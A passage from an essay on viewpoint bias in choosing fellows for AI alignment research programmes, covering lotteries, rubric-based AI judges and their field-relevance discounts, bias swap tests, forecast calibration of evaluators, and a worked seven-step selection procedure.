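Lotteries are a weak remedy for viewpoint bias. A narrow draw barely helps applicants who disagree with the evaluators, and widening it enough to help them would discard most of the information in the ratings. Lotteries make more sense for choosing among a small group of applicants whom the evaluators can't separate, where the loss of quality is small. They also create a fair comparison between people who got a place and similar people who didn't.

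### AI judges

MATS already relies on AI for part of its selection. In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the others' materials using written rubrics. For the empirical track, the total was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

and about 600 people went on to apply to streams.

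An AI judge doesn't get tired and can apply one rubric to every applicant, but the rubric can favour insiders. MATS multiplies the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. If research counts for half the total, an epidemiologist with 90 for research and 80 for everything else would get 67, while an alignment researcher with 70 for research and 75 for everything else would get 72.5. Some discount may be fair, since skills don't always transfer, and this one is at least written down, unlike a mentor's private discount. But somebody chose the figure of 0.6, and it should be tested against how applicants from distant fields perform.

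Models can also pick up the preferences of the people whose judgments they learn from. *TIGER* trained models to predict one person's ratings. A programme that did this with a senior researcher's ratings would apply her taste to thousands of applications she would never have had time to read. If several programmes used the same model, they would share its mistakes.

The main advantage of an AI judge may be that organisers can test it for bias before relying on it. An organiser can give a model the same proposal with opposite predictions, many times and in separate conversations, and compare the scores. Human reviewers would soon notice that the proposals differed only in their predictions. If the model consistently gives higher scores to the version predicting that probes will work, the organiser can change the instructions or stop using the model. This is the swap test on a large scale,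 and it requires only some computing time and the effort of writing good pairs.

### Checking evaluators against what happens

An ordinary programme could test for viewpoint bias most directly by having evaluators record forecasts and later learn how they turned out. An evaluator might give an applicant a 30% chance of producing a result that another group uses within two years. If applicants who share her worldview succeed about as often as she predicted, but applicants with other views succeed 45% of the time when she gave them a 30% chance, she has underrated those who disagree with her.

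A programme that checks evaluators' judgments against later results needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the evaluator's own school. "Another group uses the tool" is better than "leading researchers think the work is important". The programme would also have to follow nearly 400 people in each group to distinguish reliably between success rates of 50% and 60%. Lightcone keeps records of its evaluators' debates so that donors can learn whose recommendations to trust, but donors who judge those records by their own worldview may only learn who agrees with them.

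### A procedure for one fellowship round

Suppose a programme has 400 applicants, 20 places and 12 evaluators. It could combine the more promising methods like this:

1. Before reading anything, the evaluators privately answer ten disputed questions about alignment. Staff use the answers to put people with different views on each application, and include at least one who knows the method.
2. Two evaluators spend ten minutes each on every proposal, without seeing the applicant's name or prediction, and score the method independently. Staff advance the 80 with the highest averages and another 20 on whom the evaluators disagree most, provided one of the scores is high.
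3. These 100 applicants do a paid four-hour task. Three evaluators spend half an hour each on the result. They score execution first, then read the applicant's premises and record separately how likely they think those are to be true.
4. Two interviewers put the same questions to the best 40 for 45 minutes. Each candidate argues for a view they reject and says what evidence would change their own.
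5. Where scores differ widely, evaluators exchange written reasons. Staff keep the scores from before and after.
6. Twelve places go to the candidates with the highest scores for execution and reasoning. Four evaluators with different worldviews get a golden ticket each, which they can't use for a former student or colleague. Staff draw lots for the last four places among the next 12 candidates.
7. A mentor can decline a fellow whose project she can't supervise, but staff record this as poor fit and look for another mentor.

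The reading and interviewing would take about 343 hours, or 29 hours per evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers promised their recommenders almost exactly the same workload, but the work there needed more time, so the programme should budget for more. It should also recruit mentors with a range of views before the round opens, because a fellow with a golden ticket still needs someone willing to supervise them.

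If an applicant expects probes to fail, reviewers who don't know this would first score his experiments. A reviewer who believes in probes could later give the applicant's premises a 20% chance of being true without lowering the score for execution. If the applicant narrowly missed one of the first 12 places, he could still get in through a ticket or the draw.

The evaluators would also record a forecast for each fellow, and staff would compare the forecasts with the results two years later. If six of the 20 fellows in each round disagreed with most of their raters, staff would need about six rounds to detect even a 30-percentage-point difference between those fellows' success rate and that of the other fellows.
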